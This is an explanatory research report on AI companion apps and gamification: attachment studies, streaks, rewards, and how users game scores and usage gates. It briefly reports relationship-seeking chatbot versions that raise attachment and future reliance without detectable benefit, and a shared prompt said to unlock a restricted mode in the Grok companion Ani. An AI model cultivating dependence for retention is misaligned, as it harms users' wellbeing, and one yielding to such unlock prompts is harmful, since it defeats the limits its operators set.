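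These signs were seen in a general population and are not diagnoses of addiction. For most participants, liking and wanting rose or fell together. At the end, 44% chose to spend time saying goodbye to the model, although this may partly reflect politeness.

People became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions, but after a month these versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection. They did make people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A company that measured success by retention would count that as a good result, even with no detectable benefit to its users.

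Talking about emotional and personal matters for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than talking about politics did (0.06 standard deviations). Their emotional health was no worse than that of a separate group who had talked to the model only once, so Kirk and colleagues suspect that the personal conversations failed to help rather than caused harm. But the study did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions. The French trial randomly assigned people to daily personal conversations or to carrying on as usual, so its finding of harm deserves more weight on this point.

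### The case for companions

AI companions can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues found that talking to a friendly, empathetic chatbot for 15 minutes made people feel less lonely, by about as much as talking to another person, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A chatbot instructed to be helpful but not empathetic had a smaller effect, and a useless one had none. People also felt less lonely when they had a conversation every day for a week.

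This doesn't necessarily conflict with the student trial, because a conversation can make someone feel less lonely that evening without making them less lonely two weeks later. That temporary relief still matters to a person in distress. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults in romantic relationships with AI describe a companion calming them before an exam or supporting them between therapy sessions. One woman credited hers with helping her keep taking her medication. Interviews can't show how common such benefits are, but questionnaires about loneliness could miss them entirely.

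Some randomised trials have found benefits that last beyond the conversation. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that people who had a single chatbot session were less distressed a week later than people who had none. The review of AI companions describes a six-week study in which college students with a wellness-oriented companion improved more than students without one.

Other encouraging results come from structured programmes. *Therapists test an AI dating simulator to help chronically single men* (Petrova, 2026) describes a guided three-month simulation in which men practised romantic skills with a chatbot to prepare for relationships with people. The men became less lonely and distressed. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, though some might have improved without it.

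The argument for companion apps is strongest for people with few alternatives. Researchers found willing partners for the students who texted a stranger, and many of the Americans who gave up AI had relatives or colleagues to ask instead. Someone who is housebound and has outlived most of her friends may have neither option. If she stopped talking to a companion app, she might watch television instead, and De Freitas and colleagues found that a companion eased loneliness more than watching YouTube did.

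### When is heavy use a warning?

Isolated people may have the most to gain from an AI companion, but heavy use also looks most worrying among them. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which people who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. Perhaps confiding in a chatbot is bad for isolated people, or perhaps they confide most when they are doing badly. A trial that randomly gave companions to some people with few contacts and not to others could help settle this.

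Researchers in Singapore argue that companion chatbots could widen the gap between lonely and well-connected people, according to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026). They suggest that someone with friends may use a chatbot to practise for human relationships, while someone without friends may use it in place of those relationships. This reading of the evidence is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it directly.

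Heavy chatbot use is easier to interpret if we know about the rest of a person's life. A man who talks to a chatbot for an hour a day to prepare for dates, and then goes on them, is probably using it well. If he spends the same hour but has stopped eating with friends, or finds the conversations dull yet dreads missing one, that is a warning sign.

Long-standing use may also be a warning sign. In the deactivation study, people with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from the break, but people who spent more time with AI each day did not. A company would normally count long-standing users as its most loyal. However, the researchers did not randomise account age, and early adopters may differ from other people in many ways.

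None of these studies identifies a number of minutes or messages a day at which use becomes harmful. Finding one would require a trial that randomly assigns people to several amounts of use, and the French and American experiments each compared only two conditions. Kirk and colleagues did find a peak for the model's behaviour, with people becoming most attached at a moderate level of relationship-seeking (λ = 0.5) and less so at λ = 1. They estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at 0.28, more than halfway to that peak.

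## Do points, levels and streaks improve outcomes or only use?

Use, motivation and outcomes can each change without the others. Suppose an AI coach adds a streak, and the average user starts checking in five days a week instead of three. The streak has increased use. It may also have changed users' motivation, meaning how much they would want to check in if the streak disappeared. And it may have changed an outcome, such as their scores on a depression questionnaire.

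A simple sum connects use with the outcome:

change in outcome = a·b + c

Here *a* is the extra use that the game element causes, *b* is the improvement from each unit of extra use, and *c* is any effect of the game element on the outcome when the amount of use stays the same. Suppose a streak in a language app adds 20 minutes of practice a week, and every extra 10 minutes raises a test score by 1 point. The extra practice raises scores by 2 points. If learners also switch to easier lessons to protect their streaks, and this lowers their scores by 1.5 points, the streak's total effect is a gain of only half a point. An A/B test that records only minutes measures *a*, but not *b* or *c*.

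### When rewards weaken interest

Gamification researchers often explain motivation with self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. People are intrinsically motivated when they do something because it is interesting or enjoyable, and extrinsically motivated when they do it for a separate result, such as money or praise. According to the theory, intrinsic motivation depends on meeting three needs: competence (feeling effective), autonomy (feeling that one's actions are freely chosen) and relatedness (feeling connected to others).

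The same reward can support or frustrate these needs. A learner who sees that she got nine answers right, up from six last week, finds out she is improving. If the app warns her to practise before midnight or lose her streak, she may feel pushed and start to think of practice as something she does for the app.

Many experiments have tested whether rewards reduce people's interest in an activity they already like. Typically, researchers give people an enjoyable puzzle and promise some of them a reward. Later, they leave everyone alone with the puzzle and record who continues when no reward is on offer. Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 studies of rewards and intrinsic motivation in a 1999 meta-analysis. Rewards for taking part reduced people's later free-time interest by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing the task by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. Positive feedback,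 such as praise, increased it by 0.33.

Judy Cameron, David Pierce and other behavioural psychologists disputed how widely this "undermining effect" applies. In their analyses of much the same experiments, rewards did no general harm and could even increase interest in a dull task. But they also found that people lost interest in an enjoyable activity when they expected a material reward for doing it, regardless of how well they did it. The two sides disagree least about this kind of reward, which is also the kind most like the coin that three of the five largest companion apps give for the day's first visit.

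Points that buy nothing may work more like feedback than like money, so the older experiments don't settle what they do.

### More output of the same quality

Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2017) tested points, levels and leaderboards separately in *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation*. They asked 273 people to type tags describing the mood of each of 15 abstract paintings. A randomly chosen control group saw no game elements, and everyone else earned 100 points per tag. Some of those earning points also saw a leaderboard with four fictitious players, while others saw a bar filling up towards the next level. Both the leaderboard and the levels set targets of 10, 30, 60 and 100 tags.

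| What people saw | Average number of tags | Quality of tags (1 to 3) | Intrinsic motivation (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No game elements | 54 | 1.44 | 4.8 |
| Points only | 64 | 1.39 | 4.5 |
| Points and levels | 73 | 1.44 | 4.8 |
| Points and a leaderboard | 76 | 1.42 | 4.8 |

When Mekler and colleagues had people tag paintings, points alone raised the number of tags by about 19%, and a leaderboard raised it by 39%. The differences in tag quality and intrinsic motivation were not statistically significant, and people did not feel more competent. The researchers conclude that the game elements probably worked as extrinsic incentives. The extra tags benefit whoever needs the paintings tagged, but the taggers did more work without enjoying it more.

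The experiment took about 22 minutes, so it can't show what happens to interest over months. With 65 to 75 people in each group, it could also easily have missed a change in motivation smaller than about half a standard deviation. The researchers tried not to pressure anyone, so the points unlocked nothing and the instructions avoided phrases such as "you must".

*Gamification Absolved?* (2014) comments on an earlier experiment by the same team, which had similar results for motivation. It argues that such findings do not disprove the undermining effect. They do count against the simpler idea that points always spoil an activity. Mekler and colleagues also cite a longer classroom study by Hanus and Fox as a sign that game elements can reduce intrinsic motivation in some circumstances.

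### Better test results in the classroom

Tagging paintings was unlikely to benefit the people who did it much, but practice can improve a learner's skills. Across 19 studies with 1,686 participants, gamified teaching raised cognitive outcomes, such as knowledge, by 0.49 standard deviations compared with conventional teaching (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.69). The estimate was similar in the nine more rigorous studies, at 0.42 (0.14 to 0.68).

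The effect on motivation was less certain. It averaged 0.36 across 16 studies, but only 0.22 in the more rigorous ones, where it was no longer significant (−0.11 to 0.56). Huber, Cloude and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing boundary conditions of cognitive and motivational effects of gamified learning*, also found that the cognitive benefits were comparatively robust across settings. *A Meta-Analysis of Gamification's Impact on Student Motivation in K-12 Education* reports that motivation rose more among school pupils, by 0.65 standard deviations (0.44 to 0.87), but results varied so much between its 31 studies that the average is a poor predictor of the effect in any one classroom.

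Gamification can therefore improve outcomes as well as use, at least in teaching. One reason may be that teachers add game elements to lessons that already work, so *b* is positive from the start. For example, a reward that gets pupils to take better notes helps them only because better notes help them learn.

These results don't show what a streak or a points counter would do alone, because many of the gamified lessons also had stories, teams or frequent feedback. For some outcomes, combining competition with teamwork seemed to work better than competition alone. Most of the knowledge tests came after the gamified lessons, so they measured outcomes. But most studies of learners' behaviour took their measurements during the game, when a higher count may only mean that people were trying harder to score.

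### More steps while the game lasts

In exercise programmes, a watch or pedometer can record what people do away from the screen. Walking more is much closer to a health benefit than opening an app, though it is not the same as being healthier. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Gamification on Physical Activity* (Mazeas, Duclos and colleagues, 2022) pooled 16 randomised trials with 2,407 participants. The programmes lasted about 12 weeks on average, and most used virtual rewards such as badges and put people in teams.

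| Comparison | Effect on physical activity, in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| End of the programme, all trials | 0.43 (0.03 to 0.82) |
| End of the programme, without two weak trials | 0.42 (0.14 to 0.69) |
| Against people with no programme, such as a waiting list | 0.58 (0.08 to 1.07) |
| Against people with a programme but no game | 0.23 (0.05 to 0.41) |
| About 14 weeks after the programme, all trials with a follow-up | 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.26) |
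| About 14 weeks after the programme, weak trials excluded | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |

A comparison with a waiting list measures the effect of the whole programme, including the step counter and the daily goal, so the 0.23 is a better estimate of what game elements add. Most of the effect had gone by the follow-up. Mazeas and colleagues take the remaining 0.15 as a sign that gamification is more than a novelty. That interpretation is reasonable, but it depends on leaving out a weak trial. When they corrected the main result for studies that might be missing from the literature, it fell to 0.24 and was no longer significant. The listed affiliations include Kiplin, a French company that makes gamified exercise programmes.

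Participants in the games walked about 1,600 more steps a day than the comparison groups, but did not clearly do more moderate or vigorous exercise. Mazeas and colleagues suggest that the two results differed because most of the games counted steps. If so, the games mainly increased the activity that earned points.

Newer meta-analyses also find gains, though not always in the same kind of activity. *Effectiveness of Mobile Health–Based Gamification Interventions for Improving Physical Activity* covers people with cardiovascular disease, with an average age over 59. Gamification raised their activity by 0.32 standard deviations (0.19 to 0.45) across five trials with 1,075 participants. The pattern for adults is reversed in children and adolescents. *Effectiveness of Gamification Interventions to Improve Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior* reports that they did more moderate-to-vigorous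 exercise and that this increase lasted past the follow-up, but it found no clear effect on steps or sitting.

An effect can also seem to fade when the estimate has only become less certain. *mHealth-Based Gamification Interventions Among Men Who Have Sex With Men* reports that in trials of HIV prevention, men in gamified programmes had 38% fewer condomless sex acts than other men at three months (95% interval 12% to 56% fewer). At six months, the estimate was still 29% fewer, but the interval had widened to between 62% fewer and 36% more, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

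*A Gamified Mobile Health Intervention to Promote Physical Activity* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the game. In this trial, 160 students at a Chinese university received the same fitness watch, app and target of at least 150 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a week. A randomly chosen half also competed in four teams of 20. Each week, teams earned between 10 and 40 points according to their rank, and each student in the most active tenth earned their team another 20. Competitors could follow their progress on the watch and see team and individual leaderboards every Sunday.

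Over eight weeks, students in the competition walked 10,356 steps and did 71 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a day, compared with 8,242 steps and 43 minutes in the other group. They also lost slightly more body fat and improved more on a distance run.

Their depression scores fell by 4.5 points and those of the other group by 2.5. Yang and colleagues report the 2-point difference as a large effect, of 1.13 standard deviations, but they use the standard deviation of the changes in scores, which was small. Measured against the standard deviation of students' starting scores, which was 7.9 points, the difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups.

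The students in the competition could also win certificates and volunteer hours, and the top tenth received 400 yuan (about $55), so the trial can't separate the effect of the game from that of the prizes. In trials with several groups cited by Yang and colleagues, games and money each increased activity, and the combination may have worked better than either alone. Yang and colleagues registered their trial only after it had finished, which they attribute to an administrative oversight, and there was no follow-up. The difference in steps was 1.81 standard deviations, about eight times the 0.23 that Mazeas and colleagues found against programmes without a game. An effect this large is unlikely in an ordinary app without teams, prizes and researchers checking the data.

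### Depression apps with and without game elements

In mental health, researchers have mostly compared apps with game elements to different apps without them. *Examining the Effectiveness of Gamification in Mental Health Apps for Depression* (Six, Byrne and colleagues, 2021) did this across 38 studies with 8,110 participants, counting how many of nine kinds of game element each app had, including points, badges, levels and progress bars. The apps reduced symptoms by 0.27 standard deviations on average. Apps with more game elements did not reduce symptoms significantly more, and people did not stick with them significantly more.

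Game elements may still improve outcomes. Each extra element was associated with 0.03 standard deviations more improvement, with a standard error of 0.03. For an app with three elements rather than none, the data are compatible with anything from 0.09 standard deviations less improvement to 0.27 more, which would double the average benefit. The trials also differed in many ways besides gamification. MoodGYM, an online therapy course, had adherence rates of 13%, 27% and 75% in three of them, although Six and colleagues counted the same two game elements each time.

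A realistic benefit might be too small for most trials to detect. Suppose gamification increases use of a mental health app by 0.4 standard deviations, and the correlation of 0.16 that Linardon and colleagues reported between use and improvement is entirely causal. If gamification affects symptoms only by increasing use, symptoms improve by 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.064 standard deviations. A trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

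*Effectiveness of gamified digital interventions in mental health prevention and health promotion* (Aschentrup, Steimer and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 studies of healthy adults, all of which reported a benefit on at least one measure. But many of the studies compared a gamified app with a waiting list, which tests the whole app rather than its game elements. In one trial, 39% of people dropped out of a story-based game called eQuoo, compared with 67% for a plain therapy diary. The game may have kept people interested, but the two apps also taught different things, which could explain the difference.

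A Dutch trial in the review had a better design because it compared gamified and plain versions of the same eight-lesson course. But it had only 75 participants, so it could reliably detect only a fairly large difference.

Hartford, Barge and colleagues (2026), in *Practical applications of gamification in patient-centered outcomes research and digital health*, found that 18 of 24 publications on gamification in clinical trials reported an advantage. In 11 of the 18, the advantage was in patient engagement. They conclude that gamification's effect on how patients feel or function needs more research. The review was led from the drug company Regeneron.

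### What happened when GitHub removed its streak counters

Some of the best evidence on streaks comes from GitHub, a code-sharing site that stopped displaying them. Every user's profile used to show their current streak of days with a contribution and their longest streak so far. GitHub removed both counts without warning on May 19, 2016. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, reconstructed the daily activity of 433,138 programmers before and after the change.

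Long streaks became much rarer. Among streaks of at least 14 days that began on Mondays in early 2016, 4.4% lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those that began in early 2017. Many programmers had evidently been working every day partly to raise their streak count.

The counters had a smaller effect on how people spread their work. Among programmers with streaks of at least 20 days, the share of contributions made at weekends fell from 24.3% to 24.0%. Within streaks of at least 60 days, people made just one contribution on 36% of days before the change and 32% after. These single-contribution days were most common near the end of a long streak, which suggests that some people were doing just enough to continue it. Moldon and colleagues doubt that such contributions were useful, but they did not measure the quality of the code.

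Programmers may also have been copying or competing with the streaks they saw on their friends' profiles. Before the change, 38.6% of programmers who had reached an eight-day streak had a mutual contact who had also reached one. A year later, the figure was 26.5%, and the clustering of streaks among contacts had also weakened relative to chance.

A streak can still help someone reach a goal they have chosen. Moldon and colleagues separately studied more than 1,600 programmers who had signed up to challenges such as coding for 100 days in a row. Unlike a typical app streak, these challenges had an end. Some programmers gave up when the streak counters disappeared, but others reached 100 days without them, and many stopped almost immediately afterwards.

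The study has no comparison group that kept its counters, and some of the incentive remained because GitHub left a coloured calendar of daily activity on profiles. But the drop came immediately after the change, and the researchers found no drop as large when they repeated their analysis of weekend work using false dates for the change earlier in 2016.

Programmers on GitHub seem to have started new streaks almost immediately after losing old ones. When holidays and server outages ended many streaks at once, the share of programmers with a streak of a given length recovered about that many days later. This is a pattern across the whole site, however, and does not show how individuals reacted. Someone who loses a 200-day streak by forgetting may react differently from someone who can blame a server, especially if the app has played on their fear of losing the streak.

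### Rewarding a clean test instead of a visit

Addiction clinics have long used rewards very differently, in a treatment called contingency management. A patient gives regular urine samples and receives a voucher or a chance of a prize for each one that shows no drug use. Often the value rises with every consecutive clean sample and, like a streak, resets to its starting level after a positive or missed one.

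Suppose a clinic tests a patient twice a week for 12 weeks. It pays $2 for the first clean sample and $1 more for each further clean sample in a row. A patient with 24 clean samples earns

2 + 3 + … + 25 = $324

If the thirteenth sample is positive, the patient earns $90 for the first twelve, nothing for the thirteenth and $77 for the last eleven, for a total of $167 instead of the full $324. One relapse costs nearly half the money, so the patient has a strong reason to avoid it. If the clinic instead paid on the same schedule for opening a recovery app, a patient who opened it on time but used drugs every day would still get the full amount.

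Randomised trials have repeatedly found that contingency management, which rewards people for abstaining, helps them stay off drugs while the rewards last, though the benefit often shrinks once the rewards end. Rewards may undermine less enjoyment here than they would in a hobby, because few people stay off cocaine for enjoyment.

The clinic and the app company may use the same points, schedule and reset, and differ only in what earns the reward. The clinic rewards the outcome itself, since a clean test is direct evidence of the change the patient came for. An app that rewards visits has to rely on *b* in the sum at the start of this section.

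The Chinese exercise trial falls between the two. Students earned points for activity that a watch recorded, so they could not climb the leaderboard just by opening the app. The researchers tied each watch to one account and checked the raw data of a random tenth of participants every week.

Other products could also move the reward closer to the benefit:

| What the user wants | Event that is easy to reward | Event closer to the benefit |
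|---|---|---|
| To learn a language | Opening the app | Remembering last month's words on a short test |
| To get fitter | Checking in | Activity recorded by a watch |
| To be less anxious | Sending messages | Doing a planned exposure exercise |
| To be less lonely | Talking to a companion | Meeting a friend |

Rewarding the outcome itself isn't always wise. A urine test is hard to fake, but a depression score is based on the patient's own answers. If a lower score unlocked a feature, patients would have a reason to say they felt better, and those who stayed ill through no fault of their own would not get it. A mental health app would do better to reward a helpful step that the user can control.

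The user can also choose the reward. In self-reinforcement, a technique from behavioural therapy, patients reward themselves for doing something they set out to do. Kraiss and colleagues found that, in app trials, depression improved by 0.29 standard deviations more in groups whose treatment included self-reinforcement. However, only 14 groups received it, and they usually received other techniques as well. An app could support self-reinforcement by letting a user choose an evening at the cinema as her reward for making a difficult phone call, without adding to a streak.

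## How do users game the scores, and whom do gates shut out?

Once points unlock something people want, some users will look for the easiest way to earn them. A gate may then admit people who won't benefit from the feature (false admissions). It may also exclude people who would have benefited (false exclusions), and measures that reduce false admissions often increase false exclusions.

### When is faking worth the effort?

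Pupils from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school might use the number of books at home to decide whom to admit. Parents who hear of the rule can fill the attic with books nobody reads, and they will do so if a place is worth more to them than the books cost. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a model in which one side publishes a rule and the other decides whether to change its data in response.

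The same reasoning applies to the invented AI coach, which gives 1 point per message and 5 per daily check-in, and unlocks a weekly plan at 100 points. Let *G* be the gate, *s* the points a user has from real use, *k* the minutes it takes to fake one point, and *V* the most minutes the user would spend to get the plan. The user fakes the missing points if

k(G − s) < V

A trivial message takes about three seconds, so *k* is 0.05 minutes. Someone with no points can fake all 100 in five minutes, and will if the plan is worth more than five minutes of their time. Tapping the check-in button takes less effort, but the user has to wait 20 days.

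The company could respond by raising the gate. Suppose the plan is worth ten minutes of effort to everyone. Users will then fake up to 200 points, so a gate at 300 admits only people with more than 100 real points. Hardt and colleagues prove that a designer who anticipates faking can get close to the best achievable accuracy if the effort required to fake has a fairly simple structure.

But the higher gate also burdens honest users, since someone with 150 real points now has to send 150 junk messages to get in. The gate works even less well if people differ in how much time they can spare. A retired man willing to spend 20 minutes on junk messages gets the plan without sending a real one, while a nurse with 150 real points and five minutes to spare doesn't get it.

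A rule that ignores gaming can become almost useless. In one experiment in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), the accuracy of such a classifier fell from 81% on honest data to about 54%, where guessing would have achieved 50%, once the simulated people could change their data.

### When does a score reward real effort?

Some people respond to a score by doing what the designer hoped for. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models when this can happen. A person divides a limited amount of effort among several actions, and the evaluator sees only the results. A score can get people to put all their effort into a useful action only if no mix of other actions produces results at least as good with less effort.

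Suppose a teacher sees a pupil's test mark and homework mark. An hour of study raises each mark by 2, an hour of cheating raises the test mark by 3, and an hour of copying raises the homework mark by 3. To match the gains from one hour of study, the pupil needs 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying, or 4/3 hours in total. A teacher who balances the two marks properly can therefore make study the best choice, even though cheating and copying each raise a single mark faster.

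If cheating and copying each raised one of the marks by 5 an hour, the pupil could replace an hour of study with 2/5 of an hour of cheating and 2/5 of an hour of copying, or 4/5 of an hour in total. No weighting of the two marks would then persuade a pupil who cares only about the grade to study.

The coach is in a much worse position than this teacher. Suppose a useful ten-message conversation takes 15 minutes, including the check-in, while ten trivial messages and a tap on the check-in button take 35 seconds. As long as the company sees only messages and check-ins, and more of either never lowers the score, no formula can make real conversation the faster way to get the plan.

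The company needs to measure something that is hard to produce without real use. It could add a short quiz on the technique the conversation taught. If passing the quiz without the conversation takes *t* minutes, faking the whole session takes about 0.6 + *t* minutes, so *t* must be at least 14.4 for faking to take as long as the real conversation. If another chatbot can supply the answers in a minute, the quiz makes little difference.

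Kleinberg and Raghavan's model describes people who care only about the score, but many users of a coach want help and would have the real conversation anyway. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) makes the model more realistic for gates. In its version, people try to be fairly sure of passing rather than to score as high as possible. They also may not fully understand the rule, so some could work hard at something that doesn't count toward passing.

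### Points in bulk, and a prompt for Ani

Duolingo's monthly challenge used to depend on points. Learners could wait until the end of the month and then collect points in bulk, which Duolingo describes as "gaming the system". The company switched the challenge to quests, many of which require progress through the course, such as finishing a unit.

Learners could also climb the leaderboards by collecting points from easy activities. Duolingo responded by giving more points for lessons on the main path. In an experiment, a partial version of this change added about 1.1 million minutes a day, compared with 1.8 million for the full version. Kleinberg and Raghavan's model would predict this if path lessons had become a competitive way to earn points.

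Some of the extra minutes may not be extra study, though. Duolingo's learning-time formula counts most activities outside the path at half their length. If the company used that formula here, a learner who moved ten minutes from a timed game to the path would have added five minutes to the recorded total without studying longer.

People can fake step counts by buying motorised cradles that rock a phone back and forth so that it records steps while its owner sits. After the purchase, each extra step takes almost no effort.

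Chatbot users can try to skip levels by copying someone else's prompt. On July 14, 2025, the day Elon Musk announced Grok's companions, an X user posted a prompt that supposedly put one of them, Ani, into a "LVL 5" mode with more revealing clothes. The post had more than 200,000 views within a day, according to *Grok Ani AI Companion*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme. The entry does not confirm that the prompt worked. If it did, anyone could skip the levels by pasting it.

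Keeping the rule secret, as Kindroid does with its locked add-on, is one defence against gaming, but Hardt and colleagues point out that rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from who gets accepted. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy gives insiders an advantage. An app's insiders may just be the people who read its forums.

### Pupils who click through the hints

Researchers have studied gaming most thoroughly in tutoring software. Many programs give a series of hints on request, and the last one often contains the answer. Some pupils click through the hints without reading them, or type 1, 2, 3, 4 until the program accepts a number, which lets them move on without learning.

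*Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (Baker, Corbett and colleagues, 2004) reported on 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 who were learning to draw scatterplots. Two observers watched one pupil at a time for 20 seconds each, in an order set beforehand, looking from the corner of the eye so that pupils wouldn't notice. Gaming took up only 3% of the time, but 24% of pupils did it at least once.

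| Pupils | Number | Test score before | Test score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed often | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never gamed, and started with similarly low scores | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| All who never gamed | 53 | 49% | 78% |

Gaming the program correlated with lower final scores (−0.38), and the correlation remained after adjusting for earlier knowledge and general achievement (−0.34). Off-topic chatting had a weaker correlation (−0.19), which was not statistically significant. Time spent looking at the screen would be a poor measure of learning here, because a pupil who is gaming the program looks busy.

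The comparison between pupils with similarly low starting scores was only marginally significant, since it included just eight frequent gamers. Gaming may also be partly a symptom of struggling. Baker and colleagues suggest that pupils may game the steps they find hardest.

Gaming is fairly common in educational software. *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments* reports that 10% to 40% of students do it at least some of the time across the systems studied. LearnLab's *Help abuse* reports that pupils using one geometry program misused hints in 36% of their actions, or 14% if a rapid run of requests counts as one action.

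To detect gaming automatically, researchers first have people label examples of it. They then compute features from the program's logs, such as how a pupil uses help and makes errors, and an algorithm selects the features that best predict the labels. In *Gaming the System*, Baker stresses that researchers should test such a detector on new pupils, because it may recognise new instances of gaming only in the pupils it was trained on.

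Detecting gaming doesn't stop it. Baker recalls that pupils who are told to stop typically start again as soon as the teacher walks away. The lesson itself may also be a cause. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* cites a year-long study of an algebra program in which features of the lessons explained more of the variation in gaming than features of the students. Gaming was more frequent in abstract and ambiguous lessons.

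*Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, by Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, used data from a randomised trial in ten American schools, where seventh-grade pupils learned algebra with one of four programs. One gamified program helped pupils whether or not they tended to game the system, but another harmed those who did.

A plain program that held back hints and feedback until the end of each problem set may have helped pupils who gamed the system. However, an earlier analysis of the same trial found that pupils with little tendency to game did better with immediate hints and feedback. Withholding help from everyone to stop a minority from gaming can therefore harm the pupils who were using the help well.

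### Employees who run up their AI use

In 2026, some Amazon employees similarly had AI agents carry out unnecessary tasks to raise their usage totals, colleagues said in the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*. Amazon had set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and it ranked staff on internal leaderboards by the number of tokens (small pieces of text) their AI tools processed.

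Amazon had told employees that the figures would not count in performance reviews, but several believed that managers were looking anyway. When an agent does the work in the background and the employer pays for it, *k* in the coach's formula is close to zero, so even a small hope of impressing a manager can be enough to lead someone to game the figures.

A Meta employee built a similar leaderboard. It ranked about 85,000 workers and showed that they had used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026). That averages about 700 million tokens per worker. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, still defended heavy use, saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive as a result. By July, companies were finding that their AI costs had risen without a similar rise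 in productivity, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026).

Amazon dropped one of its leaderboards, Kirorank, in May. In October, it published a memo that called token counts a "deeply flawed" measure of productivity and warned against turning them into targets. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) notes that the company didn't abandon the counts, because the memo also says usage metrics correlate well with the results that matter. Managers should check whether the heaviest users' output has grown and ask the lightest users why they use AI so little. Both suggestions treat the count as a reason to look more closely at someone's work, which is much easier to defend than using it to trigger automatic rewards.

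### What happens when researchers pay for minutes?

A trial of a mental health chatbot shows how a usage threshold can affect data. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, asked 125 American adults to use an early version of a chatbot for at least an hour a week for two weeks. Each week, participants earned $50 if they used it for at least 60 minutes, or $30 if they used it for more than 30 minutes but less than 60. All the researchers worked for the company developing the chatbot.

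Three quarters of the participants reached the full two hours, and the median was 142 minutes. Their depression and anxiety scores each fell by about 1.3 points on average, but without a control group nobody can tell how much the chatbot contributed. People who used it more improved only slightly more, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.13 across different measures of use and improvement, none of them statistically significant. Some participants acknowledged using the app mainly to qualify for the money.

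Graupensperger and colleagues attribute the weak link to the payments, which made everyone's use too similar to correlate strongly with anything. This explanation is reasonable, but the data can't confirm it. With about 110 people in the analysis, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be significant, so one of 0.16, which Linardon and colleagues found in trials of older apps, would probably not have been significant. The results are compatible with either a weak link or none.

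Participants' first impressions of the chatbot correlated more strongly with improvement than their minutes of use did. Those who rated its replies as more personalised improved more (a correlation of 0.29), as did those who felt that it understood their concerns (0.22). But if a company tied rewards to such ratings, people would have a reason to inflate them too.

### Can an AI judge tell who is sincere?

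An AI model could read each message and award points only for genuine engagement, as Grok's romance meter apparently did. This would stop Ana's trivial messages, but it would also give users a reason to look sincere. When Baker and colleagues proposed an "effort meter" that teachers could use in grading, they conceded that it might reward pupils for "persuading the software" that they were trying to learn.

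Suppose the coach drops its points for check-ins and gives a point only for messages that a model classifies as sincere. A user can ask another chatbot for a hundred thoughtful messages about a stressful job and paste them in one at a time. At 12 seconds each, this takes 20 minutes, compared with 5 minutes for junk messages. The extra time will put some people off, but faking is still much faster than real conversation, which would take two and a half hours for a hundred messages.

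Other users will write their own messages but tailor them to score higher with the judge. If describing a hardship scores higher than describing an ordinary day, people may exaggerate their troubles, which a simple message count gives them no reason to do. Exaggeration is worse for a coach than junk messages, because the coach will base its advice on problems the user doesn't have.

The judge can also reject sincere people. A model that has learned to associate sincerity with long, fluent and emotional messages may give low scores to a dyslexic user who keeps messages short, an autistic user who describes a bad week flatly and literally, or someone who writes in a dialect the model often misreads. People who use AI to help them write may also seem insincere, even when every thought is their own.

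An average error rate can hide such differences. Suppose 300 sincere users apply for the plan, and 60 of them write in a way that the model tends to misread. If it rejects 30% of those 60 and 5% of the other 240, it rejects 18 + 12 = 30 people. The overall error rate is 10%, but the smaller group, a fifth of the users, accounts for three fifths of the wrongful rejections. To detect this, the company would have to check the model's errors separately for each group.

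### Who gets shut out?

A gate based on use excludes people who don't need to use the product much, even if nobody cheats and the judge makes no mistakes. Dana, who recovered after six sessions, would have had few points.

Some users would benefit from more use but can't fit it in, such as a parent who has ten quiet minutes a week. Amazon's memo sensibly says that when an employee's work does not benefit from AI, "that is a finding, not a failing." But a gate penalizes low use regardless of the reason.

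Suppose the coach has 1,000 users, of whom 500 would benefit from the weekly plan. Through ordinary use, 300 of those 500 reach 100 points, and so do 200 of the 500 who wouldn't benefit. The other 500 users have almost no points. The effort they would put in to get the plan is spread evenly from 0 to 25 minutes, so 80% of them will fake their way in if it takes 5 minutes, and 20% will if it takes 20. Suppose also that the AI judge wrongly rejects 10% of sincere users, who then give up.

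| Arrangement | Admitted users who benefit | False admissions | False exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, and nobody fakes | 300 | 200 | 200 |
| Gate, and faking takes 5 minutes | 460 | 440 | 40 |
| Gate with an AI judge, and faking takes 20 minutes | 310 | 240 | 190 |
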